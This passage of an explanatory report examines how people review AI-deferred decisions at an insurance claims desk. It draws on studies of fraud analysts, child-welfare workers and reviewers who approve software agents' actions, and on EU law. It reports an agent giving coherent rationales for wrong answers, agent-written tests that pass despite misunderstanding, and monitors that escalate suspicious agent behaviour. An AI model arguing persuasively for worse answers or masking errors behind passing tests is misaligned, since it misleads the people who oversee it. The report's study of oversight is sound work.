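The scorers may also have misplaced their trust in the model. Guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the brain waves, but the chart the scorers saw ranked breathing and pulse as the model's most important signals. Seven of the eight were still willing to adopt the system with few or no changes. They may have had good reason, since breathing problems can cause arousals and the method that ranked the signals may have been inaccurate. But the conflict with the guidelines should at least have led them to question the model or the chart.

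### Speed, satisfaction and accuracy

The next table shows the effect of adding explanations in each study. The baseline is seeing only the post in the study of moderators, and AI help without an explanation in the others.

| Reviewers | Time | Opinion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud analysts | 6 to 16 seconds more per purchase | More confident in their decisions | No significant change |
| Moderators | 1.3 seconds less per post | 84% preferred labelled highlights | No significant change |
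| Optometrists | 5 seconds more per patient | 85% liked an explained recommendation best | No significant change |
| Sleep scorers | More | Seven of eight would adopt the system | Better when checking their own work, on different recordings |

Reviewers liked explanations whether or not they helped, so the desk couldn't use a satisfaction survey to choose a display. The fraud analysts' confidence wasn't a better guide. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 27% to 36% with real explanations, but their decisions were no better and they passed on no fewer purchases.

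The moderators' explanations may have saved time because they marked the post itself, while the others added a separate panel to read. In interviews, the fraud analysts suggested something similar, using the explanations to rearrange the screen so that they wouldn't have to scan the whole purchase record. At the insurance desk, the system could open the claim file at the plumber's invoice and highlight "joint corroded", instead of listing "invoice" in a box beside the file.

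Even these studies were short. The moderators' 2,400 posts amounted to about 12 hours of work per moderator, which isn't enough to show what happens after months of reviewing cases. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, cites a 2024 pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues, in which time pressure didn't make people follow bad advice more often but made the resulting errors more serious.

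Jarmak also cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation removes the routine work through which people maintain their skills. Deferral would remove that work by design, and a new reviewer who never handles the 850 easy claims may not learn what an ordinary claim looks like.

### Child-welfare workers who knew more than the model

The fraud analysts and optometrists had little information that the model lacked. Child protection workers often have more information than the model, and two studies followed them on real cases.

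In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who take calls about possible abuse or neglect decide whether to investigate. Since 2016, a model has scored most calls from 1 to 20 based on public records, without explanation. For a time, a technical fault fed some wrong inputs to the model, so workers saw mistaken scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and checked what workers had done.

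Workers who were shown a wrong score often acted as if they had seen the right one. Among calls displayed with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a call with one of the highest scores without an investigation. They investigated 57% of the calls that carried this requirement by mistake, compared with 66% of all calls that carried it.

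A score counts as mistaken here if it differs from what the model should have calculated, whether or not it matched the danger the child was in. But the investigators' findings suggest the workers were right. Among investigated calls with displayed scores between 11 and 15, more than half of those whose score was too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

Workers could listen to the caller and open the records behind the score, where the correct information was still available. They had also learned to make these decisions before the model existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues don't know whether people hired later would do as well.

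They also see two ways an explanation could have changed the result. It might have exposed the fault, because many of the wrong inputs were zeros that a worker could have recognised as false. Or workers might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records. Either could happen at the insurance desk if it shows "previous claims: 0" next to the kitchen floor claim. A link to the claims history would make that zero easy to check.

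Distrust may have contributed to the overrides. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes earlier research in which the county's workers had been told little about how the tool worked and considered it unreliable. But general distrust can't explain why they overrode mistaken scores more than correct ones. It is also unclear whether the workers or the tool was more accurate overall. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) found the tool alone 4.5% more accurate than workers using it in one analysis and 2% less accurate in another.

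A randomised trial elsewhere gives stronger evidence that such a score can help. In Grimon and Mills's *Better Together?* (2025), teams of about five workers reviewed 4,681 reports of possible maltreatment and could see a model's score for a random selection of them. The score estimated the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. Children whose scores were available to the teams had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams did not investigate more families overall.

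The teams investigated more of the children who later proved to be at risk, but not more of those with high scores, so they didn't get this result by following the score. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score made them pay more attention to what it left out, such as a recent change in the family. The model used only past records that workers could already see, so it may have saved them from having to piece together a family's history. The gains were largest for complex reports, including those that workers had said they were unsure about.

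Both child-welfare tools scored cases of every kind, not just those that were hard for the model, and neither study tested explanations. The trial also involved teams, and a lone reviewer has nobody to question how they read a score. But the trial shows that people can benefit from a model without copying it if they have information it lacks. For the kitchen floor claim, the desk could tell reviewers which documents the model has read, so that they spend their time on the phone call, which the model can't make.

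### Approving the actions of software agents

A software agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps, such as editing code, running commands or sending payments. Many agents stop before certain actions and ask a person for approval. This request is a kind of deferred case, and the display is whatever the agent shows with it.

The insurance desk, however, defers claims when its model is unsure, while an agent may ask because a rule covers that type of action, even when it is sure. Most requests may therefore be harmless, which weakens the reason to check them. The phone call worth $960 on the kitchen floor claim would be worth only $24 if one verdict in 100 were wrong.

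Volume makes careful checking harder still. Jarmak cites a news report that AI agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 code changes a week, all subject to human review. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take over 43 person-hours per working day. The news report doesn't show how carefully people read the changes or how often they reject them.

Jarmak's guide proposes that a reviewer should count an explanation as evidence only if it makes a check possible. Suppose an agent changes the code that retries failed payments. If the agent's summary is just a claim that the change prevents overload, the reviewer can only believe or doubt it. With a test that simulates an hour of failures, the reviewer could see whether the retries stop and whether anyone pays twice.

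Tests can also give false reassurance, because a passing test covers only the behaviour it checks, and an agent that misunderstood the task may write tests with the same mistake. Jarmak warns that a passing result can speed up approval of changes whose real risk lies outside what was tested. The guide therefore recommends asking reviewers a specific question, such as which access rule changed and which forbidden request still fails, rather than whether they have reviewed the change.

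The rule follows from the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues and from Fok and Weld's argument about verification, not from trials with agents. Nearly all the research on human oversight that Jarmak draws on predates long-running agents, and few researchers have tested whether its findings apply to them. It is uncertain how much summaries or tests improve people's approval decisions.

Another approach is to ask people to review fewer cases. In a 2025 study by Kale and colleagues, described by Jarmak, monitoring software passed only suspicious behaviour to people. When one harmless case in 100 raised a false alarm, this increased the detection rate by about 15% compared with having people oversee everything. But at that false alarm rate, a million harmless actions would still produce 10,000 false alarms.

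An agent can also investigate deferred cases before a person sees them. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) gave a language-model agent uncertain payments from a synthetic dataset. The agent could look up transaction details, the original classifier's score and reasons, connected accounts, and similar past cases. On a balanced sample, it was right 65.0% of the time, compared with 71.7% for the classifier alone. When the two disagreed, the agent had usually replaced a correct decision with a wrong one, and it gave a coherent rationale each time. If the insurance desk used such an agent, its reviewers could receive a well-written argument for an answer worse than the original one.

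### What European law asks

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output
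- stop the system

The Act refers to "interpretation tools" but doesn't prescribe any particular display. A calibrated probability, shown with the model's accuracy on deferred cases, could help a reviewer meet the second and third points at least as well as a written rationale would. Awareness may not be enough to change behaviour, though, since even a stated accuracy of 50% made Lai and Tan's participants follow a model more.

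These duties don't apply yet because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They start on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws regulate. The list includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. A desk that handles home insurance claims would probably fall outside it.

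Data-protection law already applies to such a desk. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Decisions necessary for a contract are among the exceptions, but the organisation must then let people obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A policyholder whose claim the model denied by itself could ask for a person to review it.

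Involving a person doesn't automatically take a decision outside Article 22. Guidelines that European data-protection authorities adopted in 2018 require the person to be meaningfully involved and to have the authority and competence to change the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

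If the desk's reviewers approved every verdict without opening the file, the company would have trouble showing that a person had made the decision. A high rate of agreement is weak evidence by itself, because a careful reviewer should often agree with a good model. Better evidence would be a record of the answer the reviewer gave before seeing the verdict, the documents they opened, and any calls they made.

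### Displays kept for accountability

Some organisations might want explanations even if they don't improve decisions. A policyholder may ask why the insurer refused to pay, or an auditor may want to know what the system contributed. Sharma defines *auditability* as the ability to reconstruct which model outputs, evidence and rules led to a decision, and doesn't include the reviewer's accuracy in that definition.

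An organisation can keep such a record without showing all of it to the reviewer. The desk could store the model's version, verdict, probability and rationale, and leave the reviewer to decide from the evidence. This avoids the over-reliance that a verdict can cause, and it adds no reading time. Explanations added at most 16 seconds per case for the fraud analysts, which would come to 40 minutes over 150 claims.

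A fair objection to withholding the model's verdict is that the reviewer has to answer for the decision, and it seems wrong to judge them later by information the company kept from them. Suppose a reviewer approves a claim and then learns in a disciplinary hearing that the model had strong evidence of fraud. The desk could reveal the verdict after the reviewer gives a first answer and let them reconsider. Bad advice can still influence the reviewer, but the first answer records what they thought before seeing it.

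A stored rationale is useful for accountability only if people understand that it may not be the model's real reason or the reviewer's. If the reviewer denied the kitchen floor claim because the plumber said on the phone that the joint had dripped for months, the letter to the policyholder should give that reason, even if the model's rationale was about the meter readings.

Accountability also depends on what the reviewer can do. Jarmak argues that naming a person who can't reject, narrow or delay an action assigns responsibility without control. Even a reviewer with those powers may face pressure to agree. In Allegheny County, workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a call with one of the highest scores, but not to investigate it. If an insurance desk asked for written reasons only when reviewers disagreed with the model, agreeing would be easier. Asking for a one-sentence reason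 on every deferred claim would remove that difference and record the reviewer's reasoning on claims where the model's mistakes went unnoticed.
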